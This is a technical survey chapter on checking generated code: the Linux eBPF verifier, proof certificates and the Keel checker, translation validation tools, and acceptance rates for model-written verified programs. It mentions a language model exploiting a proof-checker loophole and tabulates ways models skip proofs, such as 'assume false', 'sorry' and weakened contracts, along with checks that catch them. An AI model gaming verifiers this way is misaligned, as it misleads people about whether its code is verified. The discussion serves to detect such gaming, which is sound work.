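The Linux kernel's eBPF system is the best-documented large-scale example of this problem. Developers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust to filter network traffic or monitor a system. A compiler translates them into bytecode, a simple instruction set for a machine with eleven 64-bit registers, as Gbadamosi and colleagues describe. The eBPF verifier then analyses the bytecode each time somebody loads a program. It must finish quickly, and a bug in the verifier could let a faulty program crash the kernel.

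The Linux eBPF verifier keeps five descriptions of the values each register might hold, and *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains how they work together. Four are intervals, with a signed and an unsigned interval for the full 64 bits and another pair for the lower 32 bits. The fifth is a tristate number, which records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, 01x0 means the value is 4 (0100) or 6 (0110). If the interval is [2, 6], the verifier can use this tristate number to raise the lower bound to 4.

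This exchange of information is incomplete. Suppose the interval is [10, 14] and the tristate number is 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both, but the verifier narrows the interval only to [10, 13]. A bigger weakness is that the verifier tracks no relations between registers so, like interval analysis, it has trouble with two variables that depend on each other.

The verifier compensates by following each path through the program separately, which preserves what earlier tests established but takes time. Twenty independent tests in a row create 2²⁰ paths, about a million, unless the verifier recognises that some lead to a situation it has already covered. The kernel therefore sets limits, which *SafeBPF* (2024) gives as 4,096 instructions for programs from unprivileged users and a million for privileged ones. A much shorter program can exceed the larger limit because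 the verifier counts an instruction each time it analyses it.

Paths that can never run have also caused false rejections. Suppose the tristate number shows that a register holds exactly 15, its interval is [0, 15], and the program takes a branch only if the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier narrowed the interval to [0, 10] and continued checking the branch. When it later detected the contradiction, it treated the register as if it could hold any value, and it could then reject the program for a fault in code that never runs. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which an entire cluster lost its network connections because the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a networking system for software containers, after a machine restarted.

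Their remedy is a fast test for contradictions, which increases verification time by 1.48% on average. The mainline kernel has adopted the central operation. Such a repair helps every program with the same pattern and requires no work from developers. But the kernel's verifier cannot accumulate years of refinements as Astrée did, because each new kind of fact it tracks makes the trusted code larger and every program slower to load.

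### What developers do about false rejections

Without certificates, developers have to change their programs. Jia and colleagues, who built the Rex system described earlier, searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects (Cilium, Aya and Katran) for changes made because of the verifier. They found 72 such commits and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

| Workaround | Cases | Example |
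|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded a limit | 27 | A cache became seven programs instead of two |
| Steering the compiler towards acceptable bytecode | 22 | Assembly code replaced one line of C that loads a pointer |
| Rearranging code to help the verifier track a value | 15 | Two cases that had shared code got separate paths |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 | A program gave up a valid memory access that some kernel versions reject |
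| Rewriting a standard function | 1 | Aya wrote its own routines for copying and filling memory |

The cases add up to 74, presumably because the researchers also included two issues from other projects. One of these is the cache in the first row, BMC, which speeds up a widely used data store called Memcached. Its design needs one program for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets. After the split, the seven programs had to pass information to one another through shared tables, which costs time. Even then, a loop over the contents of a packet produced too many branches, so the developers also reduced the amount of data BMC could handle. (The kernel's limits have risen since.)

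The compiler hints show a problem that a code generator would also face, because it writes C but the verifier checks the compiled code. In the pointer example, the kernel's interface declares the field as a 32-bit integer, although it represents a pointer. The compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then treated the pointer as an ordinary number and rejected a later read through it. Many programs pass only at one compiler optimisation level, so a model that has learned to write acceptable C could start failing after a compiler update.

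The workarounds add code, reduce speed somewhat and, for BMC, remove part of the program's function. They also take developers' time, particularly because the verifier's messages rarely identify the cause of a rejection, but Jia and colleagues didn't measure how much. Their count can't give a false-rejection rate either, because a search of commits misses programs that developers abandoned or repaired before committing them, and it doesn't show how many programs passed at the first attempt.

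### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

Two recent systems, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, let developers attach a certificate to a rejected program without changing the program. Both keep the ordinary verifier and require a proof only of a condition it couldn't establish. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, presented BCF as a set of proposed changes to Linux.

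*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that records two stack traces (lists of the functions in progress) in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second call starts at position u and may write up to 800 − u bytes, so it can't write past the end of the buffer. But the verifier tracks only that the start and the length each lie in [0, 800]. It adds the upper bounds, calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. An octagon analysis could record that the start and length add up to at most 800, but Cai and colleagues consider such analyses too slow and too large for the kernel.

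With BCF, the kernel instead proceeds as follows:

1. It goes back from the failed check to find the instructions that influence it.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records each calculation as an exact expression, without simplifying or estimating anything.
3. It combines the tests on the path with the claim that the safety check fails. Here the formula is roughly "0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800".
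4. It pauses and sends the formula to user space, where ordinary programs run. An SMT solver called cvc5 tries to prove that no value of u makes the formula true.
5. The kernel checks the solver's proof and continues its analysis with the new fact.

The certificate for this example has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty of those steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, to show that the write starts at u. The proof then simplifies u + (800 − u) to 800 and replaces the claim that the write ends after byte 800 with "800 > 800", which is false. The formula contradicts itself, so the safety check can't fail on this path.

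These formulas are decidable because they use fixed-width numbers and no quantifiers, but a short condition can still have a long proof. In an example from Sun, a program spreads the sign bit of a random number over all 32 bits, which gives 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of that result and −134, so the outcome is 0 or −134. The program reads an uninitialised register only if the outcome is −136, which is impossible. The verifier can't rule this out because it treats the unknown bits as independent, and −136 differs from −134 in one bit. Proving that this path can't run took 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

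Proof-Carrying BPF obtains the proofs at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier to find where proofs will be needed, then obtains them and stores them in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver, and the kernel doesn't have to pause. But the compiler's copy must need proofs at the same points as the kernel's verifier, so after a kernel update the verifier could require a proof that the file doesn't contain.

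### How many programs certificates recover

Sun tested BCF on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of them with certificates. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under about three seconds. Checking most certificates adds almost nothing to loading time. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, BCF's checker took about 12 to 13 microseconds each for 98.6% of certificates and a median of 110 microseconds for the rest. These times exclude the solver's search, which delays loading under BCF but happens during compilation under Proof-Carrying BPF.

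The 79% was measured on a collection of known failures, so it gives little evidence of how many new programs would pass. The collection also contains near-duplicates. Starovoitov (2025), a kernel maintainer, pointed out on the developers' mailing list that many of the failures looked alike. Sun (2025) replied that the 512 programs came from 1,588 compiled files, some of which shared source code, and that he had kept those for which the verifier analysed a different number of instructions or states. If one pattern of code produced dozens of the remaining files, a single kind of proof could recover all of them and raise the percentage.

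Still, BCF recovered these programs without changing their code, and the solver that finds the proofs stays outside the trusted code. Sun puts such solvers at more than 500,000 lines and the kernel's proof checker at about 5,000. The checker can be small because its rules are independent, so a developer can add one without reconsidering the others, whereas a new kind of fact in the verifier can affect every instruction. However, the first set of patches also changes about 1,400 lines of the verifier, including the code that builds the formula, and that code must be correct too.

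### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

BCF's checker is only 5,000 lines long, but it contained serious errors. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while writing a formal description of it. For some steps, the checker recorded the certificate's equation without checking it. These steps were common in ordinary certificates and made up 7.2% of all steps in BCF's own evaluation. Other bugs made the kernel read through null pointers or write past the end of an array.

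One rule was faulty because it didn't account for the limited size of machine numbers. It replaced the comparison y × a < x × a with a formula that contains no multiplication. With ordinary integers, if a is positive, the comparison is true exactly when y < x. This can fail with signed 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then y × a is 128, which wraps round to −128. That is less than x × a, which is 0, so the comparison is true even though y < x is false.

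The rule therefore lets a certificate derive a false statement, from which the remaining steps can prove anything. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every condition, and a kernel with BCF accepted their forged certificates. An attacker could use such a certificate to load an unsafe program. A language model rewarded for accepted programs might also find such a loophole, as the model in the first section did when it learned to assume a false statement.

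They first wrote Keel, their replacement for this checker, in Lean and proved that each of its 50 rules derives only conclusions that follow from the original formula. So if a certificate ends with "false", no values can make the formula true, and the safety check can't fail. The kernel can't run Lean programs, so they also wrote the checker in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean. They proved that this version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, and that it never leaks memory or performs an operation that C leaves undefined.

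A third proof bounds the checker's use of time and memory. Certificates store repeated expressions only once, so a short certificate can describe a very large expression. If each of 40 lines adds the previous expression to itself, the last line stands for a sum with 2⁴⁰ terms, and a checker that visited every term would hang the kernel. Keel starts with a budget proportional to the size of its input, deducts from it before each operation whose use of time or memory depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out. The budget never ran out in the tests on BCF's collection of certificates.

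| Measurement | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Program files loaded, of 1,588 | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Separate certificates accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Forged certificates | Accepted | Rejected |
| Checking time for 98.6% of certificates | 12–13 µs | 12–13 µs |
| Median checking time for the other 1.4% | 110 µs | 55 µs |
| Peak memory, median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |
| Peak memory, largest certificate | 8.48 MB | 9.54 MB |

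Overall, Keel checked certificates 1.3 times as fast as BCF inside the kernel. Most of the gain comes from storing each expression only once, which lets Keel compare two expressions by their positions, and from keeping them all in one array instead of allocating memory for each separately. Proving the checker correct therefore didn't make it slower, unlike the proved replication library in IronFleet.

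The proofs took considerable work, though. Keel has about 6,600 lines of C. The proof that the C code matches the Lean version takes 52,398 lines, and the proof of the resource limits takes another 12,863. Together, these two proofs alone are about ten times as long as the C code. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped develop the code and the proofs, while the researchers set out the design and the theorems. Extending the checker takes much less work, because Keel stores its algebraic rules in a table. Adding 13 rules took 633 lines of Lean and no changes to the C functions.

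Keel's users still have to trust the eBPF verifier, including the code that builds the formula, as well as the C compiler, the description of the kernel's functions and the printer that turns the Lean version of the C program into text. If the verifier leaves an unsafe case out of the formula, the kernel will accept an unsafe program that comes with a valid proof.

### When the producer cannot supply a proof

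*A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) proposed that user space supply a safety proof for the entire program, which could have replaced most of the kernel's verifier. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs became very large and the researchers gave up the project, called ExoBPF. BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF avoid this problem by requiring proofs only for the few conditions that the verifier can't settle, but they keep the verifier's other limits.

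Program size is the most important of these, since it caused 27 of the workarounds in Jia and colleagues' study. BCF's proofs can tighten the bounds of a memory access or show that a path never runs. Removing impossible paths may bring some programs back under the limit, but a program with too many real paths will still fail. Sun suggests a later extension in which user space would also describe the possible states at the start of each block of code. The kernel would analyse each block once for each supplied state and check that the results fit the descriptions of the blocks that follow. Dafny uses loop invariants in the same way, and with this extension the kernel would not have to follow every pass through a loop.

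A person or a tool would have to find those descriptions. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, requires the programmer to supply them as annotations in C programs. It verifies the annotated programs outside the kernel, then compiles the annotations and proofs together with the code for a small checker to confirm. This can handle programs for which a solver alone finds no proof, but it requires annotation work that BCF avoids.

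BCF's division of labour is a good model for a project that accepts generated code. A fast analysis can handle the routine obligations, and the gate can return the others as exact formulas for the generator to prove. The generator may use any solver or language model, and the only additions to the trusted code are a small proof checker and the code that writes the formulas. This should work best for ruling out run-time errors in fixed-width arithmetic, where a solver often finds the proof without help. Proving functional correctness usually also requires loop invariants, which the generator must invent before a solver can help.

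No certificate can make up for a fact missing from the safety policy. Suppose a program is safe only because a sensor never reports a value above 100. If the policy doesn't state this limit, the formula has a solution in which the sensor reports 101, and the solver will find it instead of a proof. The generator can add a test for values above 100, or a person who knows the sensor can add the limit to the policy.

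## Checking each translation against its source

Translation validation uses a separate tool, called a validator, after each run of a translator such as a compiler or a language model. The validator checks that the output program behaves as the input program does. The input program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, whereas proof-carrying code requires somebody to write a safety policy.

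Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in 1998. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), they demonstrated it on one program translated to C from Signal, a synchronous language like Lustre. In 2000, Necula, who had proposed proof-carrying code with Lee, applied the method to optimisations in the C compiler GCC.

### Relating two programs step by step

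Suppose a program doubles each of the n numbers in an array and adds up the results:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + 2 * a[i]
    i := i + 1
return s
```

An optimiser moves the doubling out of the loop and replaces the multiplication with a shift. The shift `t << 1` moves the bits of t one place to the left, which doubles it.

```
t := 0
j := 0
while j < n:
    t := t + a[j]
    j := j + 1
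return t << 1
```

Assume that all the numbers are unsigned 32-bit integers, which wrap round to 0 when they get too large. A validator can prove the two programs equivalent in three steps:

1. Align the programs. It matches the top of one loop with the top of the other, and one return with the other.
2. Relate the variables. At the top of the loops, i = j and s = 2t, and both programs have the same n and the same array.
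3. Prove that every step preserves the relation. At the start, all four variables are 0. Since i = j, either both loops continue or both stop. If they continue, s becomes s + 2a[i] and t becomes t + a[j], so the new s is still twice the new t. If they stop, the first program returns s and the second returns 2t, which is the same number.

By induction, the results agree for arrays of any length. The relation is a loop invariant, like those in Dafny, but it describes two programs at once. It is often much simpler than an invariant for proving functional correctness, because it doesn't have to specify what the function should compute.

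Like the seL4 proof, most validators check refinement, which is weaker than equivalence. The output refines the source if it behaves the same way on every input for which the source's behaviour is defined. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language allows. In C, a signed addition that overflows has undefined behaviour, so the compiled program may do anything. A compiler may therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true", even though on most processors the sum would wrap round to a negative number if x were the largest integer.

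### Why validators reject correct translations

*Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM* (Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett, 2011) describes a validator that checks optimisations in LLVM, a framework that many C and Rust compilers use. For the source and output of each function, the validator draws graphs of how the result depends on the inputs, then applies many rewrite rules until the graphs match. Suppose the source computes 3 + 3, multiplies a by the sum and adds the product to itself, while the output computes 6a and shifts it left by one bit. The validator needs one rule that replaces 3 + 3 with 6 and another that replaces x + x with x << 1. Without the second rule, it would reject this translation even though it is correct.

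An unfamiliar optimisation causes the same kind of failure. If a loop calls the C function `strlen` on every pass to measure a string that doesn't change, LLVM moves the call in front of the loop. Tristan and colleagues' validator had no rules for particular library functions, so it rejected this correct change.

Reordered loops make it hard to find a relation between the source and the output. If the source adds up a table row by row and the output does so column by column, the totals agree at the end, but the partial sum after one row has no simple relation to the partial sum after one column. A validator that looks for such a relation at the top of each loop won't find one.

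Solvers can also time out on short formulas. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing the test (x / y) × y ≤ x with "true", where x and y are unsigned and the division rounds down. The replacement is correct because rounding down never makes the product larger than x. But the solver turns 32-bit division and multiplication into a large circuit of yes-or-no values, which obscures this simple argument, and the validator Alive2 had no answer after two hours.

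### How many optimised functions pass

Tristan and colleagues tested their validator on 12 C programs, including GCC and the database SQLite. They ran seven LLVM optimisations in sequence and compared only the final code with the original. The validator accepted 80% of the functions. The share was close to 90% for SQLite, which they had used to choose their rules, and lower for GCC and a Perl interpreter.

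The value of the rules depended on the optimisation:

- Global value numbering, which removes repeated calculations, was the hardest to validate. About half of the functions passed without any rules, and the rules improved this dramatically.
- Moving unchanging calculations out of loops passed for 75–80% of functions without rules. The rules barely helped, because many of the remaining cases depended on facts about library functions.
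- Replacing variables with known constants had very poor results without rules. On the compression program bzip2, two groups of rules were enough to raise the share to 100%.

The researchers counted every rejection as a false alarm without checking whether LLVM had made a mistake, so the 20% is an upper limit on false rejections. The validator also assumes that the source program terminates without run-time errors. It took only about three person-months to build.

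Tristan and colleagues also quote false-alarm rates for Necula's GCC validator. The rates were about 5% when GCC removed repeated calculations and 6.3% when it unrolled loops, but only 0.1% when it assigned variables to registers and 0.01% when it reordered instructions. A project can therefore avoid many false rejections by turning off the few optimisations that cause most of them.

### From the seL4 source code to its binary

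The original seL4 proof covers the kernel's C code and assumes that the compiler is correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed this assumption by checking GCC's output. One tool converts each C function into a graph of simple steps, and another does the same for the machine code. SMT solvers then prove that the machine-code graph refines the C graph.

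To handle loops, a search program guesses matching points and relations, and a separate checker proves them by induction. For 33 of the 43 loops, the first relation that held on the initial passes was enough. The other ten took 15 attempts on average.

The researchers checked the kernel at two of GCC's optimisation levels. `-O2` optimises more than `-O1` and is seL4's standard setting.

| | `-O1` | `-O2` |
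|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 (90%) | 145 (64%) |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned because of direct hardware operations | 23 | 60 |
| Abandoned because of nested loops | 3 | 2 |
| Proof time | 59 min | 4 h 23 min |

At `-O1`, the proved functions include every function the C proof had covered. At `-O2`, GCC copied hardware operations into many more functions, which the checker then could not handle. Most of the 18 failed proofs involved loops that the compiler had restructured. For example, if GCC moves a memory write from inside a loop to after it, the two programs' memories may not match at any point during the loop.

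The researchers also had to change the kernel slightly. They replaced some short integer types with 32-bit ones because the checker couldn't handle unused bytes between the fields of a record. In one function, repeated case distinctions in a loop created too many paths for the solvers, so the researchers called a more specific function instead. They found no compiler errors.

A project that wants the complete proof has to compile with `-O1`, which makes system calls 15–20% slower. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) explains that the verified compiler CompCert would also produce slower code than GCC, and that its proofs use a different logic and a different formal definition of C from seL4's. The checker also needs maintenance. In September 2025, Spinale was rebuilding it to catch up with changes in seL4 and GCC, and had finished the part that checks proofs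 but not the part that searches for them.

### Accepting some wrong translations to avoid false alarms

Compiler developers need quick answers and have little patience for false alarms, so Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) designed Alive2 for a false-alarm rate of zero. It translates an LLVM function before and after optimisation into formulas and searches for an input on which the two differ. To keep the search finite, it follows each loop only up to a fixed number of passes. With a limit of eight, for example, it accepts an optimised function that first goes wrong on the ninth pass. Alive2 is therefore not a sound checker for functions with loops, though it is useful for finding compiler errors.

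Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses GPT-5.5 to write proofs in Lean for the cases Alive2 can't handle. Trivet divides the proof into cases, proves the routine ones itself and leaves the difficult steps to the model. At the same time, it prompts the model for inputs that would refute the optimisation. Lean checks the result, whether it is a proof or a counterexample.

Trivet was tested on 148 optimisations from LLVM's public repository, half of them correct and half incorrect. It proved all 74 correct ones, refuted 73 of the incorrect ones and left one undecided. Fourteen of the correct ones replaced a loop with a direct calculation, and Trivet's proofs of these hold for any number of loop iterations. But Trivet supports only integer instructions and a narrow class of loops. Because the optimisations all came from LLVM, the results don't show how well Trivet would handle ones written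 by a language model.

On 15 easy cases, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet took a median of 463 seconds. Of 15 correct cases chosen because Alive2 struggled with them, Alive2 proved 5 within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15, each in 21 minutes or less. A gate could therefore try Alive2's solver first and call Trivet's model only if the solver times out.

### Proving the validator itself

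A validator can contain errors, as the proof checker for Linux did. CompCert avoids this risk for some of its optimisations. Tristan and Leroy wrote validators in Rocq for instruction scheduling and for lazy code motion, which avoids repeating calculations, and proved them correct. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* cites this work as evidence that a verified compiler can contain an unverified optimisation if a verified validator checks its results.

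A validator is often easier to verify than the optimisation it checks. A scheduler may use complicated estimates to predict which order of instructions will run fastest, but the validator only has to check that the new order gives the same results. Developers can also improve the scheduler without repeating the validator's proof.

If the validator rejects a result, the compiler can stop with an error or keep the code as it was before that optimisation. Both options are compatible with a proof of correctness, because the compiler never outputs the rejected code. But stopping leaves the programmer without a compiled program, even if the optimisation was correct.

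### Generated flight monitors at NASA

Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors, small programs that watch an aircraft or other system and raise an alert when a condition is met. A compiler translates each monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks the C code each time the compiler generates it.

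One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and calls a function to turn the heating on below 18 °C and another to turn it off above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless sequence. The C program keeps only five, in an array whose oldest entry it overwrites at each step. CopilotVerifier relates the array to the latest part of the sequence and proves that:

- the five starting values agree;
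- if the values agree before a step, they agree after it;
- both programs call the same functions with the same arguments;
- the C program never reads or writes outside the array.

The proof has 5 obligations for the start and 44 for the step. Aligning the two programs is easy because one step in Copilot always corresponds to one call of a C function, and the generated code has no loops. By default, the verifier also requires that the C program never performs an undefined operation. It can instead prove that the C program fails only on inputs for which the Copilot program fails too.

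CopilotVerifier found several errors in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe memory accesses and invalid C code. One error made the sign function in the generated C return 1 instead of 0 for the number 0. The Copilot developers have fixed all the reported errors. The tool has also verified monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

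The verifier succeeded on every example in Copilot's test suite and on both case studies, but Scott and colleagues also describe correct programs that it rejects:

| Cause | Example | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | The monitor divides 150 by 255, but the C compiler has already replaced the division with 0.5882353 | Calculate the constant before generating the monitor |
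| Missing fact about an input | Adding 1 to a sensor value could overflow, although the sensor never reaches the limit | Declare the limit |
| Missing invariant | An array index alternates between 1 and 0, but the verifier allows for any value | Declare that the index is less than 2 |
| Solver time | A small change to a formula makes the proof take far too long | Rewrite the monitor or change the solver settings |

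The first problem arises because the verifier treats floating-point operations as unknown functions. It can prove that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, but not that 150 divided by 255 is 0.5882353. For the second and third problems, the verifier assumes the declared facts are true, so people have to review them, as with the facts declared to Astrée.

CopilotVerifier also checks only code compiled without optimisation. At higher levels, the C compiler may turn an array with one element into an ordinary variable, and the verifier then can't match it with its sequence. Users who optimise the final program have to trust the compiler for that step. In return, the tool took little work to build. It took just under a year and has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, because it relies on existing tools to interpret the compiled C and solve the formulas.

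### C programs that language models translate into Rust

A model that translates C into Rust can restructure the program in any way, so a validator can't rely on a fixed list of optimisations. *RustAssure* (2025) compares formulas for the return values of the two programs. Across five C projects, language models produced Rust code that compiled for 89.8% of functions, and 72% of those, or about 65% of all functions, had equivalent return values. But the tool doesn't explore every possible run, so this result is weaker than a proof. *Heimdall* (2026) requires a formal equivalence check before it accepts a Rust translation of the eBPF programs described in the previous section.

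*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, which covers runs of any length. R2C2 compiles the C and Rust programs to LLVM's intermediate language so that it can describe their behaviour in the same terms. An AI agent then writes a proof in Rocq that the Rust version refines the C version. C may represent an array as a pointer and a separate length, while Rust uses a record that contains a pointer, a length and a capacity. The proof relates both to the same abstract list, then follows the two programs step by step.

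The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol to translate 519 short C programs, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the proofs. They also ran RustAssure and an earlier tool called VERT on the same translations.

| Tool | Accepted | Difference reported | Undecided | What acceptance covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 (94%) | 26 (5%) | 7 (1%) | Every permitted input and any number of loop passes |
| VERT | 158 (30%) | 132 (25%) | 229 (44%) | Random tests and a limited number of loop passes |
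| RustAssure | 147 (28%) | 74 (14%) | 298 (57%) | The paths explored within a time limit |

Only 3 of R2C2's 26 counterexamples were genuine. In one of these cases, the C program stored the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length was 3, so the program processed three characters. The Rust version allocated the same short array but tried to process the whole string and stopped with an error. The other two translations differed from the C programs only when memory ran out, which a project might accept.

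The other 23 counterexamples were false alarms. They depended on inputs that cause undefined behaviour in the C source, such as a signed overflow, but not in the compiled version. R2C2 compares the compiled versions, so it rejected Rust programs for not reproducing behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. If these 23 translations have no other errors, R2C2's false-rejection rate is between 4.5% and 5.8%, depending on how many of the 7 undecided translations are correct.

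VERT reported differences for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and all of these reports were false alarms. In 65 cases, VERT tested impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. Another 32 arose because it required identical results even where the C program's behaviour was undefined. R2C2 avoided many such alarms partly because the researchers specified each program's permitted inputs by hand, for example that a list must not be empty.

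Excluding the undecided cases, R2C2 averaged 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, with medians of 13 minutes and $1.09. But the programs averaged only 13 lines, and one with three nested loops took more than five hours and cost $44. On a 312-line image compression library, proving the reading function took 12.6 hours and the writing function 7 hours.

### Falling back to the source

When an optimiser's result is rejected, the original code still works and can always be used instead. If the validator in Tristan and colleagues' tool can't prove an optimised function correct, the tool restores the unoptimised version of that function alone. The program still compiles and gives the right results, so a false rejection only makes it slower than it could have been. The tool handles a genuine compiler error the same way, so nobody has to work out which kind of rejection occurred before the program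 can ship.

The slowdown depends on how much of the running time is spent in the functions the validator rejects, so rejecting one heavily used function can matter more than rejecting a hundred others. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds without optimisation and 80 seconds with it, and every function speeds up by the same proportion. If the rejected functions account for a fifth of the running time, the program takes 84 seconds, or 5% longer than the fully optimised version. If they account for four-fifths, it takes 96 seconds.

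Other translations have less convenient fallbacks. A project that can't validate the Rust translation of a C function can keep the C function and call it from Rust, but that function then lacks Rust's memory safety. A Copilot monitor can't run on the aircraft until the compiler has translated it, so an engineer has to rewrite a rejected monitor or declare a missing fact.

A project that generates new code can get a fallback by first asking the model for a simple version. Once a verifier has proved that version against the specification, the model can write faster versions, and a validator can compare them with the simple one. Any version that refines the simple one also meets the specification, so the functional proof doesn't have to be repeated. If the validator rejects every faster version, the project can still use the simple one, provided it is fast enough to meet its deadlines.

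## Measuring how much model-written code a verifier accepts

A team may tolerate many rejections if it can fall back on working code, but otherwise it needs to know in advance how many tasks a model will complete. Published acceptance rates for verified programs written by language models range from under 6% to 100%, even on the same benchmark. Models have improved quickly, but much of the difference comes from what they had to write, how many attempts they were allowed and how much the verifier had to prove.

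### What an acceptance rate depends on

An acceptance rate means little unless people set the specification beforehand. A model that can change the specification can weaken it to get a program accepted.

An acceptance rate can be the share of attempts accepted or the share of tasks with at least one accepted attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the verifier accepts 200 of the 1,000 programs. The rate per attempt is 20%. If those 200 programs cover only 20 tasks, the rate per task is also 20%, but if they include two for every task, it is 100%. The rate per task determines how much work is left for people, and the rate per attempt affects the cost of generation and checking.

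Extra attempts don't make up for a small number of tasks. If a model solves 40 of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 67% to 89%.

The number of repair rounds a model is allowed can affect its success rate as much as the choice of model. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave models Rust programs with their specifications and asked for the annotations that Verus needs to prove the programs correct. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 10.5% with one attempt and 20.5% with ten independent attempts. When given its previous proof and Verus's error messages, it solved 48.5% within ten rounds of repair.

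An evaluation must also exclude files that pass because the model has skipped the proof:

| Way around the proof | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the conclusion | `assume false` in Dafny, or `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Reject these commands and list the axioms each proof uses |
| Switching off verification | `{:verify false}` in Dafny, or `external_body`, which makes Verus trust a function without checking its body | Search for the markers, or run Verus with its `--no-cheating` option |
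| Weakening the contract | Replacing a postcondition with `true`, or requiring the input array to be empty | Compare the contract with the original |

### Dafny, Verus and Lean on the vericoding benchmark

Vericoding means generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. Many are translations of the same task into Dafny, Verus and Lean. Nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten in the difficult BigNum group, and received the error messages after each failure. They could rewrite the program to make the proof easier but could not change the specification.

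| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the main comparison | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| At least one of the nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| At least one model, 172 VerifiedCogen tasks | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| At least one model, 62 BigNum tasks | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models succeeded, which allows at least 45 attempts per task. A project that accepts only verified code can also run all nine models and keep a program that passes the verifier, but it has to pay for all of them.

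Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus comes from what each one has to prove. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so `x + 1` can't overflow. Verus checks Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model must also prove that the sum fits. The model also has to keep these integers separate from the unlimited ones that Verus uses in specifications. Verus is newer than Dafny, too, so models have probably seen fewer examples of it.

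Lean requires more explicit proof steps than Dafny and Verus, which rely on SMT solvers. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than program verification. The models also got less feedback than a person writing a Lean proof, who sees after every step what remains to be proved. The models usually saw this only five times per task. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. On the BigNum tasks, which involve arithmetic on long binary numbers, the models did better in Lean than in Verus.

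The acceptance rate also depends on how strong the specifications are. Bursuc and colleagues reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because the specifications for these tasks were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8% of them. Including them would have raised the Lean rate from 27% to about 36% without any improvement in the models.

Even in the main comparison, some successes were valid proofs of specifications that did not capture what the task's description required. The researchers inspected a sample of accepted solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

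### Adding annotations to existing programs

Acceptance rates are higher when the program already exists. DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, tests whether a model can add the annotations needed to verify existing code. The best model solved 68% in June 2024. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%. Together, the models solved 97% of the programs, although some tried only part of the set.

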